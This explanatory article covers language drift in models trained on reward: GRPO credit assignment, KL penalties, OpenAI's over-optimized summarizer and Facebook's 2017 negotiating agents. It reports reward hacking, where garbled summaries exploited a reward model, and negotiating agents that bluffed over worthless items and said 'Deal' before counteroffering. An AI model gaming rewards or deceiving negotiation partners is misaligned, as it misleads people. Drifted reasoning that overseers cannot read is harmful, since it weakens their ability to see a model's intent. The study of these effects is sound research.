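# Language drift in AI systems trained on reward

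## How training on reward can change a model's language

Language drift is a shift in a language model's wording away from human usage while the model trains on a reward. Researchers have described it in small agents that bargain with each other, agents that play communication games, and large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixes English and Chinese as it works through a problem. Mild drift produces odd vocabulary and dropped grammar, while severe drift makes the text impossible for people to follow. Developers and outside evaluators read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that illegible reasoning makes it harder to determine a model's intent or predict its next action.

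### From imitation to reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the probabilities the model assigns.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of human-written text, and training makes the token the human author actually wrote more probable. The model picks up habits of wording from this text, and with them habits of thought and value. These habits are its human prior. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a drawback of imitation: people write a lot of poor text, and a model that predicts what a person would say may invent facts when it is unsure.

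Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like pretraining, teaches a model to imitate text, but from a narrower set of examples. Developers collect examples of the behavior they want, such as forum posts paired with good summaries, and train the model to reproduce them. Every token still has a target, so if the model's wording drifts from that of the examples, its error rises and training corrects it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no target text. The model writes an output, a scoring procedure returns a number, and training makes outputs that earn reward more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human judgments, or from a program that checks the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, named the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). In the common form that *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the program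 compares a mathematical answer with the known answer or runs code against tests, and the reward is 1 or 0.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer: a text, often long, in which they set out steps, try alternatives and correct themselves. Under RLVR nothing grades this text. Sullivan and Koller's formula for the expected reward shows what follows. Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought and y for the correct answer. The probability that the model answers correctly is

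P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model could write. A chain enters the formula in two places only: how often the model writes it, and how often the right answer comes after it. Suppose that one chain is in clear English and another in a private shorthand, and that both lead to the right answer nine times in ten. The model can move all its probability from the first to the second and the expected reward will not change. Should the shorthand lead to the right answer slightly more often, reward favors the shorthand.

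Developers can also grade the steps of a model's reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the company behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes "process supervision", in which a learned model scores each step. The wording of the steps then affects the score, though not always for the better, because the learned scorer has faults.

### One update, token by token

How a model's wording changes during training depends on how the training method distributes credit. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It assigns the result, called the advantage, to every token of that answer. Training then raises the probability of tokens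 with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose the first correct answer contains a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, and the word contributed nothing to the solution. It still receives +1, the same as the tokens that did the multiplication that solved the problem. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to produce the word in a similar place.

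Tokens are weighted equally only within the same answer. The original method divides each token's weight by the length of the answer, so a token in a short correct answer counts for more than a token in a long one. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most RL software now averages over all the tokens in the group instead. The original method also clips the update, which limits how much a single round of training can gain from changing the probability of any one token.

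The same Chinese word can also appear in a wrong answer, where it receives −1. If foreign words are as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the positive and negative pushes roughly cancel over many questions, leaving only chance differences in which of a handful of samples contained the word. But if switching language is even weakly associated with success, the pushes add up. GRPO cannot distinguish a foreign word that helped from one that merely appeared in a correct answer, and nothing in the reward pushes the wording back to English afterwards.

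In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. When asked for a distance in a right-angled triangle, the model produced a broken formula, needless table formatting and a run of Korean amid the English, and then the correct answer, 100. Every token, including the Korean, had the same advantage of 2.6458.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on q, the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. The definitions in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) imply that a correct answer gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). Lou and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so if only one is correct, it gets √7, or 2.6458, and each of the seven wrong answers gets about −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups with nearly all answers right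 or nearly all wrong yield larger advantages. This matters for drift because a lone correct answer to a hard question gets the strongest reinforcement, and so does any stray text it contains.

Lou and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in the rewarded answers of a smaller Qwen model over its first 50 updates. The errors made up between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they analyzed. These counts include miscalculations and irrelevant detours as well as malformed text, so they do not measure drift, but they do show that GRPO continues to reward text that did not help.

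The same researchers then reduced the credit for tokens much rarer than the model's own predictions would suggest. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for the smaller model and from 40.6% to 43.8% for the larger. When they instead cut the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate, the smaller model scored 27.0%, against 31.7% with the targeted cut. Much of the unusual wording that GRPO reinforced in these models therefore seems not to have helped them. The largest model had only seven billion parameters, however, so the experiment leaves open whether unusual wording ever helps a larger one. It also did not separate foreign words from other rare tokens.

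### KL divergence and the KL penalty

To say how far a model has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)),

with the sum over all possible outcomes i. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It becomes very large when P often produces things that Q considers nearly impossible.

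Suppose that at some point in a sentence the starting model gives a probability of 99% to an English word and 1% to its Chinese equivalent, and that after training each has 50%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. The divergence of the starting model from the trained one is about 0.64, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution comes first. Over a whole text, the divergences at successive tokens add up.

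Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. The definition is exact, but the divergence can't be computed because nobody has the full probability distribution of human language. They treat that distribution as a fixed, unknown point. In practice, the model's own distribution at the start of training has to be used instead.

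This is the basis of the KL penalty. In its usual form, training maximizes

reward − β · log(P_trained(text) / P_start(text)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that has become much more probable than it was at the start now costs something. In the example above, the log ratio for the Chinese word is log(0.5/0.01), about 3.9. With β at 0.04, writing the word costs about 0.16, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model will pay that price if the word raises its chance of success enough. If the word does nothing, the penalty should gradually squeeze it out again.

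*DeepSeekMath* used this value of β but subtracted the divergence directly from the training objective rather than from the reward. In a variant with several rounds, the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so the penalty slows the model's drift but does not limit how far it can drift in total. Lou and colleagues trained all their models without a KL penalty, so none discouraged the Korean in the triangle problem.

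The penalty also discourages any departure from the starting model, whether it improves the reasoning or introduces misspellings. A developer who raises β to keep the language legible therefore holds back improvements in reasoning too.

### The summarization experiment of 2020

An early experiment at OpenAI shows what the KL penalty limits. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned pretrained models on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens that the posters had written themselves. Then they showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. Finally, they used RL to train the summarizing model to score well on the reward model, with one reward for each complete summary and a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model.

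This worked well in moderation. Human labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers then varied the strength of the penalty. As it weakened, the quality of the summaries, as judged by humans, first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept climbing. At the weakest penalties, those scores were anti-correlated with the human preferences they were meant to predict.

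OpenAI's account of the work shows three summaries of a post in which a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The first two are in ordinary English. The third, from a heavily optimized model, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and becomes less coherent as it continues. Stiennon and colleagues report a divergence of 250 for their over-optimized model, which is more than five per token over the 48 tokens the task allowed. If the figure uses natural logarithms, a typical token had become well over a hundred times as probable as it was before training on reward.

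Over-optimization damaged the content of the summaries as well as their wording. Stiennon and colleagues write that such summaries "do still reflect the rough gist of the post", which slightly overstates their accuracy. The summary says the man stubbornly postponed something, but in the post he asks whether it is too late. Other over-optimized summaries, about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent, repeat the same phrases about stubbornness and a reasonable compromise that somebody refused, and end in the same misspelled plea for help. The model had found a formula that scored well and fitted every post to it, even when that changed what the post said.

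Unlike in RLVR, the reward model in this experiment scored the language itself. The garbled text earned high scores because optimization had pushed the summaries toward kinds of text the reward model had never seen, where its scores were worthless. One stated purpose of the KL penalty was to prevent this; the other was to keep the model from always producing the same few outputs. When a program checks only the final answer, garbled wording can't earn a higher score by exploiting a reward model's errors, but the wording can still change without being rewarded. Sullivan and Koller therefore exclude reward hacking of the 2020 kind and limit their analysis to language that is new but internally coherent.

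Both kinds of training start from a model that learned its language from people, and both can make that language strange to people. This drift could be a sign that reward is overriding what the model learned from humans, including its patterns of thought and value, or it could be a change in wording that leaves the underlying thinking mostly the same.

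## Facebook's negotiating agents of 2017

Probably the best-known case of language drift comes from a bargaining game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI research laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. In some early training runs the agents stopped writing coherent English, and newspapers later turned this into a story about alarmed engineers shutting down a secret language.

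### The game and the human dialogues

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items and must divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to ten points for the whole pool. Every item has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so they can't both score ten. The players exchange messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. Both get nothing if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

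Lewis and colleagues first collected games between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. They produced 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn. They reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average.

The supervised model was a small recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It learned to predict each word of the human dialogues given one player's items and values, and another component learned to predict the final split. The model had no pretraining on other text, so all it learned from humans came from a few thousand short conversations about books, hats and balls. The case therefore provides little evidence about how reward affects the habits of thought and value that a model learns from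 a large body of human writing.

When the supervised model played against itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human-written training data, and Lewis and colleagues judged the overwhelming majority of the others to be fluent English. They give no such figure for the agents they trained on reward, so the 76% is not a measure of drift.

The model was a weak negotiator. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk on the work, Lewis showed one agent saying it would take everything and the other replying "Sounds good to me!"

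### Bargaining for points

In the RL stage, an agent played a complete game, and training then reinforced its words if its score beat the running average and discouraged them if it fell below, giving later words more weight.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents this way, the language diverged from human language. They report this in one sentence and did not measure it or test its cause, but the rules of the game suggest an explanation. Points depend on the split the agents enter at the end, and words affect the score only through their effect on the partner. Suppose an agent starts to write "ball ball" where a person would write "I want two balls". A partner that has learned only from human dialogues will often misread this and enter a different split. Both then score zero, and the agent learns to stop writing it. A partner that is also learning can adapt, because when it happens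 to respond well, it earns points that reinforce the response. Eventually "ball ball" works as well as the English sentence. The agents also used the same parameters for reading and writing, so any change in how an agent wrote could change how it read.

Lewis and colleagues took two precautions against language drift. They let only one agent learn and made its partner a fixed copy of the supervised model, which responded best to the kind of English in the human dialogues. After every four RL updates, they also made one supervised update on those dialogues, at five times the RL learning rate, to pull the wording back toward what people had written. A fixed partner alone might not have been enough, because it responds to any string of words, and a learning agent could stumble on garbled strings that make it concede, much as OpenAI's summarizer found text that its reward model scored too highly.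 The researchers did not test the precautions separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

The researchers also tried a method called rollouts, which improves an agent's choices without further training. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the highest expected score.

### Scores against the model and against people

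The table gives average points out of ten, the agent's first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Against the supervised model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

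RL greatly improved the agent's scores against the supervised model, its practice partner. Against people, the RL agent scored 4.3 points, fewer than the supervised agent's 4.7. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless say RL agents outperformed supervised ones in negotiations with humans. This is true if one compares each agent's score with its human partner's, or counts only games that ended in a deal, where the RL agent averaged 6.4 points and the supervised agent 6.2. With rollouts, the RL agent averaged 8.0 points in completed deals, and the people it played averaged 7.1.

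The difference came from games that ended without a deal. The agents that pursued points tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. The supervised model eventually accepted, but people often chose to get nothing instead. The supervised model, which was the RL agent's practice partner, had learned people's wording but not their readiness to refuse a bad deal, so the RL agent never had to deal with such refusals in training.

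Despite the precautions, the RL model still diverged somewhat from human language. Lewis and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on messages that people had written. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. It was 5.47 for the supervised model and 5.86 for the RL model, so the RL model gave the words people used about 7% less probability on a geometric average.

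Lewis and colleagues also ranked real human messages among 2,083 alternatives according to each agent's preferences, where a lower rank means a more human-like agent. The average rank was nearly the same for the supervised model (521.8) and the RL model (517.6), but it was 844.1 for the supervised model with rollouts. That agent was not trained on reward. It drew its candidate messages from the supervised model but chose among them to score points. Lewis and colleagues caution that such divergence may reflect different decisions about what to say, and does not necessarily mean worse language. A measure of distance from human text can therefore rise because of a change in an agent's wording or in its strategy.

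### Bob and Alice

Lewis's slides show part of the garbled conversation that made the work famous, and the linguist Mark Liberman's Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces a longer transcript from *The Atlantic*. The paper itself does not include the conversation. An agent labeled Bob writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other, labeled Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". They continue with small variations for several turns.

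The words are all English and suit the game, but the grammar is gone. Researchers call this loss structural drift. Some fragments resemble things a human player might have written, such as an offer of "everything else" or a remark that balls have zero value "to me", but the agents may no longer have used them that way. The transcript also lacks the number of items, the players' values and the final deal, so a reader can't check any translation against the outcome.

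In the most popular translation, repeated words stood for quantities. This idea seems to come from an example given by Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers. Snopes, a fact-checking site, quotes him from the magazine *Fast Co. Design* as saying that if he said "the" five times, a listener might take it to mean that he wanted five copies of an item. Batra was explaining how a code could arise, and he did not say in the quotation what Bob or Alice meant. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* reported that the researchers believed the repetition showed the agents working out how many of each item to take, but it named no researcher and described no test. IFLScience called the idea "one suggestion" and warned that it could be wrong.

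Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, presents the suggestion as fact, translating a line much like Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Bob's line contains five i's, so the translation fits it only if the two before "can" are ignored.

Alice's lines fit the theory worse. In the longer transcript she repeats "to me" at least seven times in every line, but the whole pool held at most seven items of three kinds, so a count of balls could hardly reach seven. The number of repeats also barely changes when she switches from "zero" to "a ball". Four of her six lines break off on a stray "to", possibly because they hit a length limit, in which case the limit set the number of repeats. Bob's i's vary more and could stand for quantities.

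Researchers could test the claim that repetition conveyed quantities by comparing the repeats with the splits the agents entered over many games. A better test would be to add or remove a repeat and see whether the partner entered a different split. Lewis and colleagues report neither test, so the claim remains untested.

Some evidence suggests that the garbled messages helped the agents negotiate. A spokesperson for the laboratory told *The Atlantic* that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful negotiations, and Lewis told Snopes that the agents had, in some sense, a simple language they could use with each other. Two books, one hat and three balls can be divided in 24 ways, so two agents choosing at random would seldom agree. But agents that train together could also settle on a default split that needs no messages, and "sometimes" is too vague to compare with chance.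 The published scores come from agents trained with the precautions, so they don't show whether the drifted language earned more points than English or just didn't lower the score.

Lewis and colleagues describe a reward with no bonus for brevity, and Alice's lines run to about twenty words, compared with 7.6 in an average human turn. Both facts count against the claim, made in several reports and repeated by Kahn, that the language was efficient. Liberman accepted the word "language" in the loose sense of "machine language". He doubted that the exchange had the word, phrase and sentence structures of a human language, but said there was too little information to tell.

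### The story of the shutdown

Facebook itself had disclosed the drift in its post announcing the research. It said that when both agents kept learning, they "developed their own language for negotiating", and it described the fixed partner and the training on humanlike text that prevented this. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, dates the post to June 14, 2017, and traces what happened next. *Fast Co. Design* printed lines from Bob and Alice on July 14. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization. Between July 30 and August 1, several news organizations reported that Facebook had shut its AI down.

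The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) was among these reports. The newspaper later amended it to stress that the researchers had abandoned the experiment because the programs weren't doing the required work, not out of fear.

The shutdown story had a small basis in fact. Lewis told Snopes that in some experiments the agents "weren't using English words as people do — so we stopped those experiments" and used additional techniques to get the intended behavior. He said there had been no panic and the project had not been shut down. The team wanted agents that could talk to people, and a private code was useless for that. Business Standard quotes Batra as saying on his Facebook page that changing the parameters of an experiment was not the same as "shutting down AI". The dates support their account, since Facebook had published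 the remedy more than six weeks before the shutdown headlines.

The word "secret" was also misleading, because the researchers could read every message, even if they couldn't always interpret it. The agents gained no points by hiding anything from them, and the early runs didn't reward being understood by people. The runs offer no evidence that the agents tried to escape human oversight, though they do show that a system can become hard to read without trying to escape it.

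### Feigned interest in worthless items

The paper also reported that agents used deception in ordinary English. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent asked for an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as though making a concession. In their printed example, two hats are worth five points each to the RL agent with rollouts, and four books and a ball are worth nothing to it. The agent offers its human partner the ball in return for everything else. When the partner refuses, the agent asks for only the hats. The partner accepts and gets six points, and the agent gets all ten.

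Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Nobody programmed the tactic, but the example is weaker evidence of deceit than it first seems. A person who asks for nearly everything and then settles for less may be bluffing or may just be starting high. A model that imitates people poorly might also ask for worthless items by mistake. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the supervised model or human players made such requests, so it is unclear how much pursuing points increased them. They also note that deceit requires guessing what the other side believes, but rollouts, which simulate the partner's replies, can find a bluff that works without representing the partner's beliefs.

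The tactic may have come from the human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues describe the human players as generally honest, which leaves room for some bluffing, and according to Facebook's post, people regularly use this tactic. Rollouts could select a move that the supervised model had learned from people but seldom used. In that case, the pursuit of points would have made a human habit more frequent rather than introducing a foreign one.

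The RL agent with rollouts sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came near the end, and the other side rarely kept bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore predicted that offers beginning this way would succeed. The messages were still grammatical, but "Deal" no longer reliably signaled acceptance, a small example of what researchers call semantic drift.

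Agents whose English stayed intact still behaved differently from the people they had imitated. They bluffed and made false agreements in language that would have passed any test of fluency. Later work on the same game casts some doubt on how readily reward teaches such tactics. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained language models through self-play on a modified version in which a player's reward could also depend on the partner's score. The dialogues became less diverse, but the training did not appear to teach high-level strategic reasoning or negotiation tactics.

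## Agents in communication games

Facebook's negotiating agents learned from human dialogues and from points at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the points alone would have produced. Communication games separate the two influences. One agent has information that another needs, and both earn a reward when a message conveys it. Some researchers started such games with agents that had never seen a human sentence, while others used agents that could already write English and measured how much of it the agents retained.

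The main experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks. The agents that translated through English, for example, had single recurrent layers of 256 units and had learned English from transcribed talks. They had learned only a vocabulary and some grammar from human language, so these experiments, like the negotiation game, are evidence about wording and word meanings rather than about thought or values.

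### Agents with no human language

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents on a simulated plane with colored landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and all agents shared one reward. At every time step, an agent could move and emit one of 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start.

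During training, some symbols came to stand for landmark colors and others for actions, and agents combined them into messages meaning, for example, "go to, green". The action symbol usually came before the color, because the listener could start moving toward the middle of the landmarks before the color symbol identified its target. Such a code is compositional, which means that its messages combine parts that keep their own meanings, as English sentences do.

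The compositional structure came from more than task reward. Mordatch and Abbeel also penalized large vocabularies, subtracted a little reward for each symbol, and added a reward for messages that let other agents predict the sender's goal. They attribute the structure partly to the vocabulary penalty. When they switched the symbols off, the agents instead pointed with their gaze if others could see it, walked to the target to guide a partner, or pushed the partner there.

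In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied how the communication channel affects the language agents develop. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent saw an object, and a questioning agent knew which two of its attributes it had to report. The agents exchanged single symbols over two rounds before the questioner guessed. The researchers varied the number of available symbols and the answerer's memory, training the agents on 80% of the objects and testing them on the rest.

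| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

The agents answered every training question correctly in all three settings, but used a very different code in each. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own two-symbol names, like catalog numbers. This code failed on new objects because they had no names yet.

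In a game studied by Kottur and colleagues, the questioner had three symbols and the answerer had twelve, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The agents did not use them that way. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer replied with pairs of symbols whose meaning depended on the task and the round. Each symbol acquired a stable meaning only when the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both.

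The test had only 78 questions, six for each of 13 new objects, so 74.4% corresponds to 58 right answers. The differences are still large. As with RLVR, agents earned the same reward for any successful code.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found a code that reverses Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency for frequent words to be short, which appears in every human language studied so far. A speaker network had to send a listener network a message identifying one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up a thousand times as often as the rarest. In the setting closest to human alphabets, with 40 symbols and messages of up to 30 symbols, the most frequent inputs got the longest messages. The average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.7 letters for common English words, with both averages weighted by frequency.

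Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Even before training, listener networks represented long messages more distinctly than shorter ones, and the speaker faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and frequent inputs got shorter messages. People seem to need the same pressure, since human players in an experiment the researchers cite also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

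The long messages were mostly one symbol repeated. The inputs in this game contained no quantities, so repetition like Alice's "to me to me" in the negotiation transcript can arise without any counting scheme.

Agents in these games developed languages with human-like structure when researchers imposed limits that people face, such as a small vocabulary, a poor memory or the effort of speaking. An agent that has learned English starts with structure that those limits helped to shape, but it has that structure only as a learned habit, and its reward may not depend on keeping it.

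### From French to German through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a task in which every message can be compared with a correct one. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both first learned translation from transcripts of TED talks, then trained together on French, English and German captions for 30,000 photographs.

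The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The second agent learned from the correct German by supervised training and could adapt to whatever the first one wrote. The basic game did not grade the English. Messages tended to grow very long through repetition, so the researchers capped each one at the length of the French sentence.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to stop the English from drifting. One added a reward for messages to which a separate language model, trained on English text, assigned a high probability. The other, which they call grounding, added a reward for messages from which an image-matching network could identify the right photograph.

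The translation scores are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The language model in this table was trained on an encyclopedia corpus and two sets of captions.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
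| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With the language model | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| With both constraints | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Under the plain reward, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by eight points. Six of those points came from the German translator adapting to captions, since it gained that much with its partner frozen. Letting the English change added about two more, but that gain is uncertain, with only three runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Both constraints improved the German as well as the English, so the code that developed under the plain reward was worse for the task as well as for human readers.

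For a photograph of an old man in a black jacket, the drifted agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second agent still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The message contained no word for "man", so the agents had presumably found another way to express that meaning.

In one trained pair, "punk" had come to mean "child". Lee and colleagues found 35 examples whose English reference contained "child", and one agent used "punk" in 15 of them. The German agent translated it as "Kind", the German word for "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have acquired the meaning during the game. Presumably one agent produced "punk" by chance and the German agent adapted to it, as a learning partner in the negotiation game could adapt to "ball ball".

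The language-model reward repaired grammar much better than meaning. Lee and colleagues checked how often the agent produced a word when the reference translation contained it. With the language model, the rate rose from 22% under plain reward to 55% for the word "to", and from 36% to 84% for full stops. Nouns went from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the photographs brought nouns to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives back to 33%.

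Swaps like "punk" still occurred under the language-model reward, though less often, and the researchers saw none once they added grounding. Agents trained with the language model alone wrote messages that were slightly more probable as English than those of agents trained with both constraints, but that matched the correct translations less well. Judging only by fluency would therefore have favored the agents whose words had drifted further. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, two agents could agree that "democracy is a political system" means two elephants and a lion, and every sentence would still be grammatical.

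### Describing one picture out of two

The translation study compared messages with reference texts but did not test whether people could use them. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested this with a game in which a speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker began as a captioning model trained on human descriptions and received a reward of 1 when the listener chose correctly and −1 when it chose wrongly. In most runs the listener learned alongside the speaker. After training, human listeners played with the speakers.

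Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift and give a measure for each.

| Kind | What moves away from human usage | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | Log probability of the message under a language model that sees only text |
| Semantic | What words refer to | Log probability under a model that also sees the target picture, and word overlap with human captions |
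| Pragmatic | What a listener is meant to conclude from the message | The trained listener's success rate minus the human listener's |

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) keep the first two kinds of drift but list functional drift as another, in which words lead to unexpected actions. They give the example of an agent that agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade. The negotiating agents' false "Deal" also fits this category. In *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a review of the field, Brandizzi (2023) notes that most studies of agents using human language rely on automatic scores such as BLEU. Pragmatic drift is hard to detect with these scores because it depends on how a person would take the message.

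Before any training on reward, the captioning model's sentences had an average log probability of −8.6. After training on reward with no KL penalty, the average was −442. When asked to describe a camping scene, the model wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The score is summed over the words of a message, so the length of these repetitions accounts for part of the drop. The measure of semantic drift also fell, from −7.7 to −280.

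A KL penalty brought the two figures back to −11.8 and −10.8. For the same scene, the speaker now wrote "mike is sitting on the tent". This is good English, but Mike, a boy in the cartoons, was not on the tent. Success with human listeners is better evidence about drift than one such error, which proves little because the captioning model made mistakes before it was trained on reward. Its earlier description of the same scene put the hat on the wrong child.

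| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no captions | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen captioning model, direct reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioning model, listener-predicting reranker | 83% | 86% |

These figures come from the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The speaker with no human language communicated nearly perfectly with its own partner, but its messages were useless to people. Tuning on reward made human listeners less accurate. The penalty reversed some of that loss, but they still did better with the original captioning model. As in the negotiation game, practice with a trained partner raised scores with that partner but lowered them with people.

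The rerankers kept the captioning model frozen. For each picture, the model produced 20 candidate captions, and a small separate network chose one. Reward changed only this second network, so it could influence what the speaker said but not how the captioning model built sentences, much as the negotiating agents' rollouts selected among messages from the supervised model. One version of the reranker scored captions directly. The other predicted which picture a listener would choose after hearing each caption. Of all the speakers that generated their own captions, this second version was the most successful with people.

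Freezing the captioning model did not stop every kind of drift. The direct reranker produced "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" referred to the ground, according to Lazaridou and colleagues. Since the captioning model never changed, that sentence must have been among its 20 candidates. The reranker apparently learned from reward to select one of the model's occasional mistakes and use it to communicate. The method also needs candidates that suit the task, and the researchers expected it to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the pictures at all.

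They then tested whether drift could occur when every message was fluent, true English, by having the reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When reward trained only the reranker, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When reward could also change how both agents processed images, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

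In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had formed a private convention, perhaps using the sentence to mean that the hat was yellow or that the target picture had darker pixels. The four-point drop for people is modest, but it reflects a change in meaning that nobody could detect by inspecting the sentence, because a person wrote it and it was correct.

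People also form private conventions, and Brandizzi points out that human languages drift as speakers adapt to one another. In the trained pairs, however, neither agent had to remain intelligible to anyone else. Lazaridou and colleagues tried Facebook's remedy of a fixed partner by retraining some speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and no longer changed. The speaker with the KL penalty improved with people from 69% to 75%, but a speaker that practiced captioning and the game together fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, so a fixed listener is only a partial remedy.

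### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues based their remedy on iterated learning, an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples produced by the previous one. Regular patterns survive because a learner can infer them from a few cases, while arbitrary ones tend to disappear. The researchers call their version "seeded" because it begins with agents that already know a human language.

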